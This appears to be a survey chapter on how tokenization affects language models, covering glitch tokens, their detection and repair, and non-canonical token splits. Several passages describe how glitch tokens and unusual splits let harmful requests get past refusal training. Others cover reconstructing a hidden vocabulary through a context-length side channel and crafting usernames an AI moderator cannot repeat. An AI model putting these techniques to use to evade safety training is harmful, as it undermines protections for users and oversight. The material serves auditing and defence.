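The same thing happens whenever a prompt stops inside what would have been a single token. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) prompted OLMo2-1B with "Hello wor", and the model gave "ld" a probability of about 0.0005. When the prompt was just "Hello", the model gave " world" a probability of 0.03. Removing the space and three correct letters made the right word about 60 times more likely.

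In English, users can avoid the problem by ending a prompt with a complete word and no space. This does not always work in Chinese, which has no spaces between words; in German, which joins words together; or in code, where one token often contains several punctuation marks. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to repeat a sentence or piece of code and supplied the beginning of the answer, which ended after a complete word or punctuation mark but in the middle of a token. The table gives the percentage of correct continuations from Qwen3-32B for these prompts and for the same prompts shortened to the previous token boundary.

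| Text | Prompt ends at a token boundary | Prompt ends inside a token | With token healing | With ByteSampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 93.9 | 15.4 | 99.1 | 100 |
| German | 89.5 | 16.4 | 83.2 | 100 |
| Code | 88.5 | 5.1 | 94.1 | 100 |

Larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same family, and often did worse. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have learned the tokenizer's patterns more thoroughly.

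The last two columns show the effect of two remedies that need no retraining. Token healing removes the prompt's last token and requires the model's continuation to begin with the removed characters. This can fail when more than one token needs to be removed. ByteSampler, developed by Hayase and colleagues, finds every token sequence the tokenizer could have produced for a text that starts with the prompt, and chooses among them according to the model's probabilities. On this task, it needed only about one extra run of the model per prompt.

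Chat systems rarely have this problem, because special tokens separate the user's message from the reply, but the problem can return when a researcher writes the first words of the reply for the model.

Multiple-choice tests often involve the same choice about a space. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the researcher compares the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token. Some researchers add a space after the colon and score "A", while others leave it out and score " A". *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two methods in 15 models.

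Scoring the letter together with its space gave every model higher accuracy on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 points, enough to move Qwen 2.5 72B ahead of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct into first place. On another test, HellaSwag, Qwen gained more than 11 points. Most models' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely. After "Answer:" the tokenizer would normally produce the letter with its space, even though the list of options contains the letter without one. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned step by step before answering, the gain in accuracy was only 0.5 points and not statistically significant.

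### Edits that change only the tokens

Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, looked for cases in which a model changes a word's tokens but not its text. They bracketed 5 percent of the words in news articles, excluding common function words, and told models to replace each bracketed word and leave the rest unchanged. The models came from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and had 270 million to 30 billion parameters.

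In more than 11,000 trials, the researchers distinguished successful replacements from two kinds of failure. In one, the model repeated the word with the same tokens. In the other, which they call a phantom edit, it wrote the same word with different tokens. Phantom edits occurred in every model family and at every size, and larger models did not consistently do better.

Ayoobi and colleagues describe eight types of phantom edit. Some involve spaces or line breaks, as when " February" becomes "February". Others split a word differently, so that *unbelievable* becomes [un, bel, ievable], *HIV* becomes [H, IV] and *rights* becomes [right, s]. In Gemma3-4B, 72.2 percent of phantom edits replaced one token with one other token, which the researchers attribute mainly to words being stored both with and without a leading space. Overall, 78 percent kept the number of tokens the same, 19.7 percent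 increased it and 2.3 percent reduced it.

Ayoobi and colleagues conclude that the models mistake a change of tokens for a change of word. The brackets could explain many of the cases more simply. A word directly after an opening bracket has no space in front of it, while the same word in running text usually has one, so a model that copies the word and only adds or drops the bracket will often change its token. This would be an ordinary failure to follow the instruction, with the new token as a side effect. The brackets do not explain why a model would split *unbelievable* into three pieces, so the cases with new splits are better evidence of a problem with tokens.

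The researchers also blocked the output tokens that had produced phantom edits. The rate of phantom edits fell to between 0 and about 5 percent in all models, and most models also repeated fewer words with their original tokens. The researchers take this as evidence that the models could have found a suitable replacement all along. The result does suggest that, but blocking tokens that spell the original word makes the word harder to repeat, whatever caused the repetition. A better test would leave out the brackets and list the words to replace separately, so that copying a word would not change its spacing.

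### Capital letters and attention

Capitalization can change both which tokens a model receives and how it processes a word. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) changed the capitalization of test questions without changing the words. They tested nine text models and four that also process images. In most versions, they capitalized the correct answer differently from the rest of the text.

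In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writing the answer in capitals and everything else in lower case raised the share of attention on the answer by 2.05 percentage points and accuracy by 1.85 points. Alternating capitals, as in *cOrReCt*, raised attention more, by up to 2.77 points, but lowered accuracy by up to 2.88 points. The seven text models without a separate reasoning phase showed similar patterns. In the two text models that reason before answering, attention barely changed and accuracy usually changed by less than half a point.

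Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one multiple-choice test rose from 29.6 to 44.4 percent when the correct answer was in capitals and the rest in lower case. Such gains are hard to interpret. Some of the increase may come from a general tendency to treat capitals as important, but the model could also have picked the answer because it looked different. This problem affects the attention results less.

Dillitzer and colleagues argue that tokenization does not cause the effect, since it appeared with three types of tokenizer. But all three types usually give a word in capitals different tokens, and often more of them, so finding the effect with all three does not rule out tokenization as the cause. Capitals also change activations deep in the network. In layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, activations for text with a capitalized answer had an average cosine similarity of 0.496 with those for normal text,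 and alternating capitals reduced it to 0.341. Researchers could separate the effect of capitals from that of extra tokens by repeating the test with words that are a single token in both forms.

### Matching spaces and capitals in experiments

Many interpretability experiments use contrast pairs, prompts that differ only in the property under study. Suppose a researcher looks for a direction that represents danger by comparing activations on *Bomb* at the start of one sentence with those on *cake* in the middle of another. The words differ in capitalization and leading space as well as meaning, so the direction will partly represent capitalization and spacing, and it may work less well on *bomb* in the middle of a sentence. Both words should therefore have the same position, spacing and capitalization, and preferably the same number of tokens.

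Probes have the same problem if researchers train them on a list of separate words and then apply them to running text, where most words follow a space. A leading space can have a large effect even on a simple measurement. Land and Meister calculated MorphScore, which measures how well tokens match morphemes, for an ordinary BPE tokenizer and counted words kept as a single token as correct. English words scored 0.19 without a leading space and 0.70 with one.

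Researchers who score answers by a single token should check which form of the answer the tokenizer produces after the prompt. A model that is about to answer " Yes" may give "Yes" or "YES" a very low probability, so a score based on the wrong form would underestimate its tendency to agree. Adding the probabilities of all the forms would reduce this risk.

Matching the forms makes a comparison fair, but it can also hide a blind spot. A probe trained and tested only on words with a leading space may fail on the same words in quotation marks. Researchers can check for this by training the probe on one form and testing it on the others. If it fails on a rare form, the language model may have had too few examples to learn a good embedding for that form, but this explanation is unlikely if the form is common in ordinary text.

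## Tokens the model hardly saw in training

Under-trained tokens are tokens that rarely or never appeared in a model's training data. They are also called glitch tokens, because a model can behave strangely when a prompt contains one. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that GPT-2 and GPT-3 represent as a single token, including the leading space.

### The discovery of " SolidGoldMagikarp"

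Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found these tokens by accident. They had clustered GPT's token embeddings to see whether neighbouring tokens have related meanings, and they looked up the token nearest each cluster's centre. The same few odd strings kept turning up, although they rarely belonged to that cluster. These tokens were among those closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

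When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". It repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions gave evasive answers such as "I can't hear you", insulted the user or spelled out a different word. It sometimes gave different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0, a setting at which a model always picks the most likely token and so should give the same answer every time. The researchers guess that several answers were almost equally likely, so tiny rounding errors decided between them.

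They then asked the GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary, and it failed on a few thousand. They gave these to ChatGPT in lists of 50, and it failed to repeat 374 of them. They classed about 133 as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused". Many of the confused ones were fragments such as *bsite*, which ChatGPT repeated as "website". A fragment like this may be common in the training text, but it nearly always appears after the same letters.

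### Where unused tokens come from

The merge procedure itself produces some of these tokens. In the toy corpus, later merges absorbed *lo* into *low* and *es* into *est*. A model trained on that corpus never receives *lo*, so it never learns a useful embedding for that token. If a user then types *lost*, the tokenizer returns [lo, s, t], and the model's first input vector is close to random.

GPT-2's vocabulary has similar leftovers. Its tokens are numbered in the order in which the merges created them. " TheNitrome" is number 42089 and " TheNitromeFan" is 42090, so the next merge absorbed the fragment.

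This explains the fragment but not the whole username. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that OpenAI built the tokenizer from web text that included Reddit threads, game logs and back-end text from online shops, then trained the models on more carefully selected text. A string that is frequent in the tokenizer's text gets a token even if it is missing from the models' training text.

A single file in a tokenizer's training data can give a model tokens that it hardly sees in its own training. The developers of StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, published their tokenizer's training data, so *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) could trace some of the model's strangest tokens. Several came from a list of solutions to a word game, sorted by Swiss German dialect. Errors in preparing text can also produce such tokens. The vocabulary of Yi 9B, a Chinese-English model, includes *nConsequently*,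 possibly because software mishandled the code for a line break, \n, before the word.

Other tokens are unused for technical reasons. UTF-8 text uses only 243 of the 256 possible byte values, but many tokenizers have an entry for each of the 256. Developers also reserve special tokens so they can add functions later without changing the vocabulary. Jamba, a model from AI21, has 1,542 special tokens that its training never used.

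### Finding them from the embeddings

Land and Bartolo developed a method for finding these tokens without relying on people to notice odd strings. It first decodes each token into text and encodes that text again. If this doesn't return the original token, the token is unreachable, meaning that no ordinary text produces it. In Cohere's Command R models, more than 1,400 emoji tokens that developers had added by hand were unreachable. Land and Bartolo excluded unreachable tokens and tokens that contain only part of a character, because neither kind is suitable for automatic test prompts.

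The next step looks for traces of missing training in the embeddings. Besides the embeddings for its input, a model has output embeddings, which it uses to calculate the probability of each possible next token. At every training step, the model gives every vocabulary entry a probability, and training pushes down the entries that were wrong. A token that never occurs is always wrong, so training moves the output embeddings of all such tokens in much the same direction. Let Eᵢ be the output embedding of token i, and u the average output embedding of tokens known to be unused. The indicator is the cosine distance

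Cᵢ = 1 − (Eᵢ · u) / (‖Eᵢ‖ ‖u‖).

A value near zero means that the token's embedding points the same way as those of the unused tokens.

Land and Bartolo rely on this indicator for models with tied embeddings, which use the same vectors for input and output. If the embeddings are untied, a very short input embedding is a simpler sign that a token is under-trained. Gradient updates change a token's input embedding only when the token occurs in the input. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every step. If decay removes 0.003 percent of an unused embedding per step, about 5 percent of its original length is left after 100,000 steps.

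Finally, Land and Bartolo tested the model on the 2 percent of tokens with the most suspicious values. Their prompts repeated a token several times, which makes the model very likely to produce that token next if it is a normal one. They counted a token as confirmed under-trained if its probability stayed below 1 percent in every prompt.

The researchers checked the method on OLMo v1.7, whose training data is public. The indicators closely tracked how often each token had occurred in training. When they tested nearly the whole vocabulary, they confirmed 191 tokens, more than 90 percent of which they had already found by testing only the top 2 percent. The table shows results for OLMo and some of the other models they examined.

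| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 993 | 14 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |

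GPT-J and Pythia are similar in size and were both trained on the Pile. But GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer, while Pythia uses one built from the Pile, and GPT-J has 14 times as many confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo uses the same tokenizer as Pythia but was trained on different text, and its count is also high. The count depends on how well the tokenizer and the training data match, rather than on either alone. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed as under-trained in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

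The counts are incomplete. In Qwen1.5 32B, 83 percent of the tested tokens failed, so there were probably more failing tokens below the 2 percent cut-off. The counts also depend on how many reserved tokens a tokenizer accepts as ordinary text.

### Under-trained or merely confused?

Later studies report far more glitch tokens because they use broader definitions. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) asked models to repeat each token once and counted every wrong answer. It found 4,743 glitch tokens in the chat version of Llama-2-7B, about 15 percent of the vocabulary, whereas Land and Bartolo had confirmed 20 in Llama-2-7B. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also counted tokens that a model could not spell or whose characters it could not count, and found that between 12 and 20 percent of the vocabulary was faulty in each of ten models. In Llama-3.1-8B, a quarter of the faulty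 tokens failed only the character-counting test.

A model probably saw more than a few examples of most tokens in a group that makes up 15 percent of its vocabulary. Fan and colleagues' examples from DeepSeek-V3-0324, an open model from 2025 with 685 billion parameters, suggest that at least two different problems are involved. When they asked the model to repeat *Azalera*, it wrote "saysay", as if the token had no useful embedding. But when they asked it to spell *ispiele*, the end of the German word *Beispiele* ("examples"), it wrote "e-x-i-m-p-l-e". The model had apparently learned what the fragment usually means without learning its letters, so this token was not untrained.

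Newer detection methods also rely on the model's behaviour. Fan and colleagues describe one that looks for abnormal activations and another that looks for tokens after which the model's predictions are unusually uncertain. The second guides its search with gradients, which show how changing the input would affect that uncertainty. Such methods can find faults that embeddings do not reveal. But researchers can't tell whether a token was under-trained or only familiar as part of one word without also checking the embeddings or the training data.

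### Well-trained tokens that fail in unlikely pairs

Byte-level tokenizers can also merge bytes across the boundary between two characters. This produces an incomplete token, which contains part of a character and needs a neighbouring token to supply the rest. Llama 3.1 has 1,224 of them. In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) suspected that models depend too heavily on the usual neighbours of such tokens.

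One example is ट能, a letter used to write Hindi followed by a Chinese character. Each takes three bytes. The tokenizer puts the first two bytes of the Hindi letter in one token, and its last byte in a second token with the whole Chinese character. Both tokens can be common in other contexts, but they almost never appear side by side.

To rule out under-training, Jang and colleagues ranked the tokens in each vocabulary with Land and Bartolo's indicators and discarded the lower half. They then combined the remaining incomplete tokens into up to 100 pairs per model, each mixing two scripts. For comparison, they built pairs of complete tokens that had received a similar amount of training. A pair counted as a failure only if the model could not reproduce it in any of four prompts.

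They also repeated the test with the same text split between characters, so that the Hindi letter and the Chinese character had separate tokens.

| Model | Failures with incomplete tokens (%) | Failures with pairs of complete tokens (%) | Failures with the first text cut between characters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 0 | 5 |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77 | 20 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33 | 0 | 12 |
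| Mistral-Nemo | 73 | 1 | 1 |
| Command R | 49 | 8 | 55 |

Failures fell in four of the five models, although the new split should have made the task harder, because the tokenizer never produces it and the model has to repeat more tokens. Strings that mix Hindi and Chinese are rare in any training text, but that rarity can't explain why the same string works when it is split into other tokens. Too little training on the particular pair of tokens could still explain it. Jang and colleagues could not explain why Command R was an exception, but they suggest that its vocabulary, about twice as large as the others, may have affected how its tokens were trained.

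Developers can prevent most incomplete tokens by forbidding merges across character boundaries, but removing every partial character can leave a tokenizer unable to represent some text. *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8* proves that a byte-level tokenizer with fewer entries than there are Unicode characters must either lack some characters or allow invalid byte sequences. Unicode has about 155,000 characters, more than the vocabulary size of many models.

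### Repairing a finished model

Retraining a large model to fix a few hundred tokens would be expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper repairs. GlitchProber, an early method, corrects abnormal activations while the model is running. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi et al., 2026) presents GlitchEdit, which instead changes the embeddings of faulty tokens and needs no training.

Fan and colleagues' method, GlitchCleaner, adds small trainable branches to the MLPs in a model's later layers. They put the branches there because the activations of glitch and normal tokens differed most in the MLPs, and the difference grew in deeper layers. The branches switch on only if the input contains a known glitch token, and they add less than 0.1 percent to the model's parameters. Across five models, GlitchCleaner repaired 86.9 percent of glitch tokens on average, compared with 50.1 percent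 for GlitchProber. It slowed Llama-2-7B-chat from 66.3 to 62.8 tokens per second.

The repair rate may overstate how well the repair worked. Fan and colleagues trained the branches on the faulty tokens with the right answers, using the same wording as in their detection test, so a branch could learn to repeat a string without learning anything about what it refers to.

GlitchPatch replaces each known glitch token in a prompt with a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same text, and leaves the model unchanged. Choosing the sequence is difficult. Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the merge rules that create glitch tokens, which forces the tokenizer to use smaller pieces. In Llama-3.1-8B, this repaired 37 percent of the faulty tokens but broke 10 percent of the normal ones, so the total number of faults rose. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, deleting the rule for *rastructure* stopped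 the tokenizer from building *Infrastructure*.

They therefore search for a replacement for each token separately. The program lists ways to spell the token using normal tokens, tests up to eight of these spellings on the model, and keeps the best one if it passes further tests. A table stores these replacements, so tokens without an entry are unaffected. Tang and colleagues compared all four methods on the same ten models.

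| Method | What it changes | Tokens repaired (%) | Average preparation (hours) | Extra response time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | activations | 24.6 | 2.19 | about 9.2 |
| GlitchEdit | embeddings | 58.4 | 4.28 | 0 |
| GlitchCleaner | added branches in the MLPs | 70.7 | 10.41 | about 1.0 |
| GlitchPatch | input tokens | 85.1 | 0.89 | under 0.1 |

(The preparation times are for eight A100 processors. The extra response time for GlitchPatch assumes that one request in ten needs a replacement.)

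Splitting every glitch token into characters or bytes repaired only 48 to 54 percent of them in the three models where it was tried, so the choice of pieces matters. About 5 percent of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, mostly single characters or bytes, have no alternative spelling in normal tokens. A developer also has to rebuild the table whenever the model or its tokenizer changes.

A model can pass repetition and spelling tests more easily than it can use a word correctly. Tang and colleagues also had five models copy sentences, complete computer code, and answer questions about names that contained glitch tokens. GlitchPatch raised average accuracy from 45.2 to 67.8 percent, which left about a third of the answers wrong.

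### Missing features and missing refusals

If a token never occurred in training, the model couldn't learn to connect it with a concept, so we shouldn't expect a probe or an SAE feature for that concept to respond to it. The SAE usually hasn't been trained on the token either, since researchers train SAEs on activations from ordinary text. Any probe or SAE output at that position may be noise from the token's arbitrary embedding.

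The model may still know the concept under other tokens. Tang and colleagues give the example of *fortawesome*, a name connected with a library of website icons. The model described a game about building forts when it received the name as one glitch token, but it described the icon library when a space divided the name in two. GlitchPatch restored the relevant answer without the space. An interpretability researcher who examined only the single token would have wrongly concluded that the model knew nothing about the library. Before concluding this, researchers should check the token's embedding and test the same string split into other tokens.

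A glitch token can also make the text after it harder for a model to predict. Tang and colleagues measured how well models predicted the 32 tokens that followed a glitch token. The GlitchPatch repair lowered the total surprisal of the same 32 tokens by 3.8 percent on average.

This side effect probably matters more for safety than the meaning of the faulty token. Most known examples are usernames, pieces of code or fragments of ordinary words, so there is little reason to train a model to refuse them. But they could keep the model from refusing the rest of a request. Tang and colleagues placed glitch tokens in 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models, and 23.4 percent of the replies were unsafe. GlitchPatch reduced this to 6.1 percent without changing the text of the requests. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* also found that glitch tokens can help harmful requests get past safety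 training, and its researchers informed nine affected companies.

The drop from 23.4 to 6.1 percent is good evidence that the choice of tokens affected safety, because the text stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about untrained tokens, because the researchers drew the tokens from their broad list, which includes many that models had seen often but could not spell or count. Repeating the test with only the tokens that Land and Bartolo's method confirms as untrained would show whether missing training is responsible.

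### How often users meet them

A token is under-trained because it is rare in the training text, and what people type is often similar to that text, so most users will seldom meet one. Tang and colleagues searched four standard benchmarks and found a glitch token, by their broad definition, in 1.9 percent of the questions. The share was 0.6 percent for school mathematics and 7.6 percent for programming. GlitchPatch had a replacement for 489 of these cases but changed the result in only seven, improving five and worsening two.

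Benchmarks do not represent every use. Product databases, log files and source code contain the kind of strings that gave GPT-2 its strange tokens. An AI agent reading these files could come across such a string without any user typing it, and a single wrong identifier can make a program fail. Jang and colleagues point out that someone could deliberately choose a username that an AI moderator cannot repeat, so that the moderator could not name the account to block.

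### What outsiders can check

Land and Bartolo's main method requires the model's embeddings, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish. If the tokenizer is public, an outsider can still look for tokens that the model probably hardly saw in training. OpenAI had published the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and several open models use versions of it, so Land and Bartolo already had a list of suspicious tokens from those models. All of OpenAI's models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of these tokens. GPT-4o has a new tokenizer with its own problem tokens, some apparently from Chinese advertisements.

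For Anthropic's Claude 2, they used a published tokenizer to look for long tokens contained in even longer ones, as " TheNitrome" is in " TheNitromeFan". One candidate was *CandidateFaciNum*, part of *iCandidateFaciNum*. Some of these strings caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none did in Claude 3, which seems to have a different tokenizer.

This dependence on the tokenizer limits standard tests. garak, an open-source security scanner for language models, prompts a model to repeat strings from Rumbelow and Watkins's list. If the model uses another tokenizer, " SolidGoldMagikarp" may reach it as several ordinary pieces, which it can easily repeat. The model can then pass the test regardless of how it handles the under-trained tokens in its own vocabulary.

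An outsider can sometimes reconstruct a model's secret vocabulary. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) does this by exploiting the limit, N, on how many tokens a model can process at once. The prompt first states that the user's favourite colour is red, then repeats a candidate string 3N/4 times, then asks for the colour. If the string is one token, the whole prompt fits and the model can answer "red". If it is two tokens, the repetitions take up 3N/2 tokens and the first sentence no longer fits. Every BPE token longer than one byte is made by joining two shorter tokens, so the search can start with single bytes and build up. On GPT-2, the search recovered tokens including " SolidGoldMagikarp". But even testing every pair of bytes takes 256² = 65,536 prompts, each filling most of the model's input, so a complete search would be expensive.

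The cause of a strange answer is hard to establish without access to the model's vocabulary or embeddings. Tang and colleagues cite reports from 2025 and 2026 of apparent glitch tokens in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. One is a bug report about ChatGPT repeating a token endlessly, which could have other causes. A model might also misinterpret a string that it repeats correctly.

*Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026), a position paper, notes that developers seldom identify under-trained tokens, and calls for auditing tokenizers carefully and including them in security tests. Developers can audit a tokenizer before they train the full model. Land and Bartolo recommend preparing text the same way for the tokenizer and the model, checking for unreachable tokens, and examining the embeddings after a small trial run.

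Publishing the vocabulary would let outsiders repeat some of these checks, but it can also reveal what the developer trained the tokenizer on. According to *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026), rare entries are the best evidence of whether a particular dataset was included, because common strings get tokens with or without it. Removing the rare entries makes the dataset harder to detect, but the way the tokenizer then splits the dataset's text can still reveal that it was included.

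## The same text cut into different tokens

GlitchPatch made models safer by replacing tokens without changing the text. Almost every prompt has many non-canonical tokenizations, so researchers can run the same kind of test on it. The prompt stays identical byte for byte, so if the answer changes, the cause must be either the split itself or the model's lack of training on it.

### Twenty benchmarks in three tokenizations

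Zheng and colleagues tested three post-trained models on 20 benchmarks, with the questions in their canonical tokens, split randomly into smaller tokens, and split into single characters. The table shows how much of its normal score each model kept on average, and its accuracy on one of the benchmarks, the multiple-choice test MMLU.

| Model | Score kept, random split (%) | Score kept, characters (%) | MMLU, canonical (%) | MMLU, random split (%) | MMLU, characters (%) |
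|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4 | 90.8 | 71.7 | 68.0 | 64.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7 | 79.4 | 68.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1 | 62.0 | 59.5 | 43.2 | 30.4 |

These results are surprisingly good for models trained on canonically tokenized text, but the share of the score kept overstates them, because guessing among MMLU's four options already gives 25 percent. When the text was split into single characters, OLMo kept 51 percent of its MMLU score but only 16 percent of its points above guessing (5.4 of 34.5). Qwen kept 84 percent of its points above guessing.

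All three models kept more of their scores when they wrote a short answer than when they had to pick an option immediately. Zheng and colleagues suggest that writing helps because the models answer in canonical tokens, so each new word gives them more familiar context. Scores also generally fell as the researchers split the text into more tokens. *Tokenization gauge symmetry in language modeling* reports a similar pattern in how well several open models predict text. The proportional change in their loss depends on how many tokens the new split has compared with the canonical one.

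### Tasks that become easier

Zheng and colleagues built four tasks in which they expected Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to do better with a non-canonical tokenization, and it did in all four.

| Task | New split | Accuracy, canonical (%) | Accuracy, new split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | characters | 66.5 | 73.5 |
| Find words whose first letters spell a given string | characters | 49.7 | 57.4 |
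| Choose the right description of a piece of code | characters | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | groups of three digits from the right | 36.5 | 70.2 |

Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes [100, 000, 0] and 100000 becomes [100, 000]. The token *100* stands for a million in the first number and a hundred thousand in the second. Grouping from the right, as commas do in written numbers, gives [1, 000, 000], and the last token always holds the hundreds, tens and ones. Switching to this grouping nearly doubled Llama's accuracy without further training.

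The model had an ability that it did not show with its usual tokens, as with the rhymes that probes detected only after researchers separated the letters. Here, though, the text stayed the same and only the tokens changed. A low score on a task that depends on letters or digits is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

### Fluent answers come with instruction tuning

To find out when models acquire this robustness, Zheng and colleagues tested OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 models from different stages of training on requests split into characters. After pretraining alone, neither model could write a sensible answer. Asked for a recipe, one began "I aam glade tio hear", as if replying to a friendly message. At most 32 percent of the words the pretrained models wrote were among the 10,000 most common English words. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, produced most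 of the improvement.

The researchers then fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, and changed one part of the procedure at a time. With the normal procedure, 79 percent of the words in its answers were common English words. The model remained robust when they trained it to predict the requests as well as the responses, and when they replaced the chat format with plain "Question" and "Answer" labels. But the share of common words fell to 7 percent when they joined request and response without any marking, and to 18 percent when they kept the chat format but used the beginning of each response in place of the request. To become robust, the model apparently has to learn that a request and its answer are separate turns, and that the answer need not continue the style of the request.

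Zheng and colleagues propose that models understand non-canonical text but take it to be misspelled. A pretrained model continues the supposed misspellings, while a fine-tuned model answers in normal English. Two tests on Llama-3.1-8B support this. When asked to repeat a re-split word and correct any typos, the pretrained version succeeded 90.8 percent of the time and the post-trained version 92.0 percent. When asked to pick the misspelled word from a pair containing a real misspelling and a correctly spelled word in unusual tokens, the two versions scored 48.2 and 55.8 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

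The second test is less convincing, because a model that misunderstood the question would also score about 50 percent. Testing the same models on a misspelling and a normally tokenized word would rule this out. The first test does show that the pretrained model could already recognize re-split words. Fine-tuning mainly taught it to respond to them coherently.

### Partial symmetry

In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) used versions of OLMo-2-7B saved during pretraining to measure how close the model is to exact symmetry under re-splitting, which would mean processing every tokenization of a text in the same way. For a model with no such symmetry, a new split would turn the prompt into noise.

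They took programming tasks from the HumanEval benchmark, split each prompt in various ways, and recorded the residual stream at the prompt's last token. For a given layer, let h₀ be this vector for the canonical prompt and h_μ the vector for alternative split number μ. The displacement is

x_μ = h_μ − h₀.

With S alternative splits and vectors of D numbers, the average displacement is x̄ = (1/S) Σ x_μ. Jain and colleagues report its length, ‖x̄‖, and the variance around it:

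variance = Σ ‖x_μ − x̄‖² / ((D − 1)S).

Suppose D is 2 and two splits give displacements of (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), with a length of 3, and their variance is (1 + 1) / (1 × 2) = 1. The average measures the shift that all the alternative splits share, and the variance measures how much they differ.

During pretraining, both measures fell considerably in the early and middle layers, though not to zero, but the average displacement grew in the final layer. The model was learning to represent different splits similarly, even though its training text contained only one of them.

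In Jain and colleagues' numbering, layer 32 is layer 31 after a normalization step that rescales the vector. The growth in this final layer may therefore only be existing differences made larger, rather than a sign that the model did something new with the split. The larger differences can still affect the answer, because the model calculates the next token's probabilities from the rescaled vector.

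Typos produced much the same pattern as re-splitting: the average displacement settled in every layer but the last. Some of the symmetry may therefore come from a general tolerance of messy text. The displacement measure is an absolute distance, so it depends partly on the length of the activation vectors, which can change during training.

The remaining differences affect what the model writes. Jain and colleagues ran the post-trained OLMo on several splits of each task, always taking the most likely next token so that only the split could change the answer. The model failed more often than with canonical prompts, but it solved some programming tasks it had repeatedly failed with the canonical prompt. Its failure rates on canonical and re-split prompts fell together during training, with a large drop at supervised fine-tuning. Robustness to new splits seems to grow with the model's general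 ability to do the task.

Partial symmetry means that a new split usually leaves the model's understanding of the task intact but can still change its answer. The two measures imply different problems for a probe trained on canonical text. A shift that all splits share could push every activation past the probe's threshold, but researchers could correct this by subtracting the shift. Variation between splits would be harder to correct, because no single subtraction would work for every split.

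### Why understanding may carry over further than refusal

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* that Geh and colleagues (2025) found models refuse harmful requests less reliably under non-canonical tokenization. Most users cannot choose a model's tokens because chat services receive text and encode it canonically. The finding still matters for models that people run themselves and for what it suggests about safety training.

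One explanation is that models get far more practice understanding words split into pieces than refusing requests written that way. Pretraining text is full of names, rare words, typos and code that the tokenizer splits into pieces. A model learns to assemble words from pieces on every subject, and this skill carries over to new splits. Models learn to refuse from a much smaller, curated set of examples in canonical tokens. *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression*, a research agenda posted online, makes a similar argument and warns that safety training on canonical text alone may not generalize.

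This explanation is incomplete, because models also learn to answer fluently from canonical examples, and Zheng and colleagues found that this ability carries over well to other tokenizations. Refusal may carry over less well because a model answers by default but has to detect something in the request to refuse. Suppose a model refuses when an internal signal of harm exceeds 1, and a request normally produces 1.1. If splitting the text differently weakens the signal by a tenth, to 0.99, the model complies, although it still understands nearly everything in the request.

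Another possibility is that new splits make all trained behaviour less reliable, not just refusal. Researchers could test this by comparing refusal with a harmless behaviour learned at the same stage of training, such as answering in a requested format. If both deteriorate equally under the same splits, refusal needs no separate explanation.

### Training on varied tokenizations

If lack of practice is the problem, developers could train models on several tokenizations of each text. One such method, subword regularization, was first developed to improve translation. According to *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026), researchers later combined it with a related technique and raised the scores of multilingual models by up to 2.5 points on XTREME, a collection of language tasks. DeepSeek-V3's developers used a limited version, randomly splitting some tokens that contain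 several punctuation marks, but Zheng and colleagues note that the developers did not publish a test of its effect.

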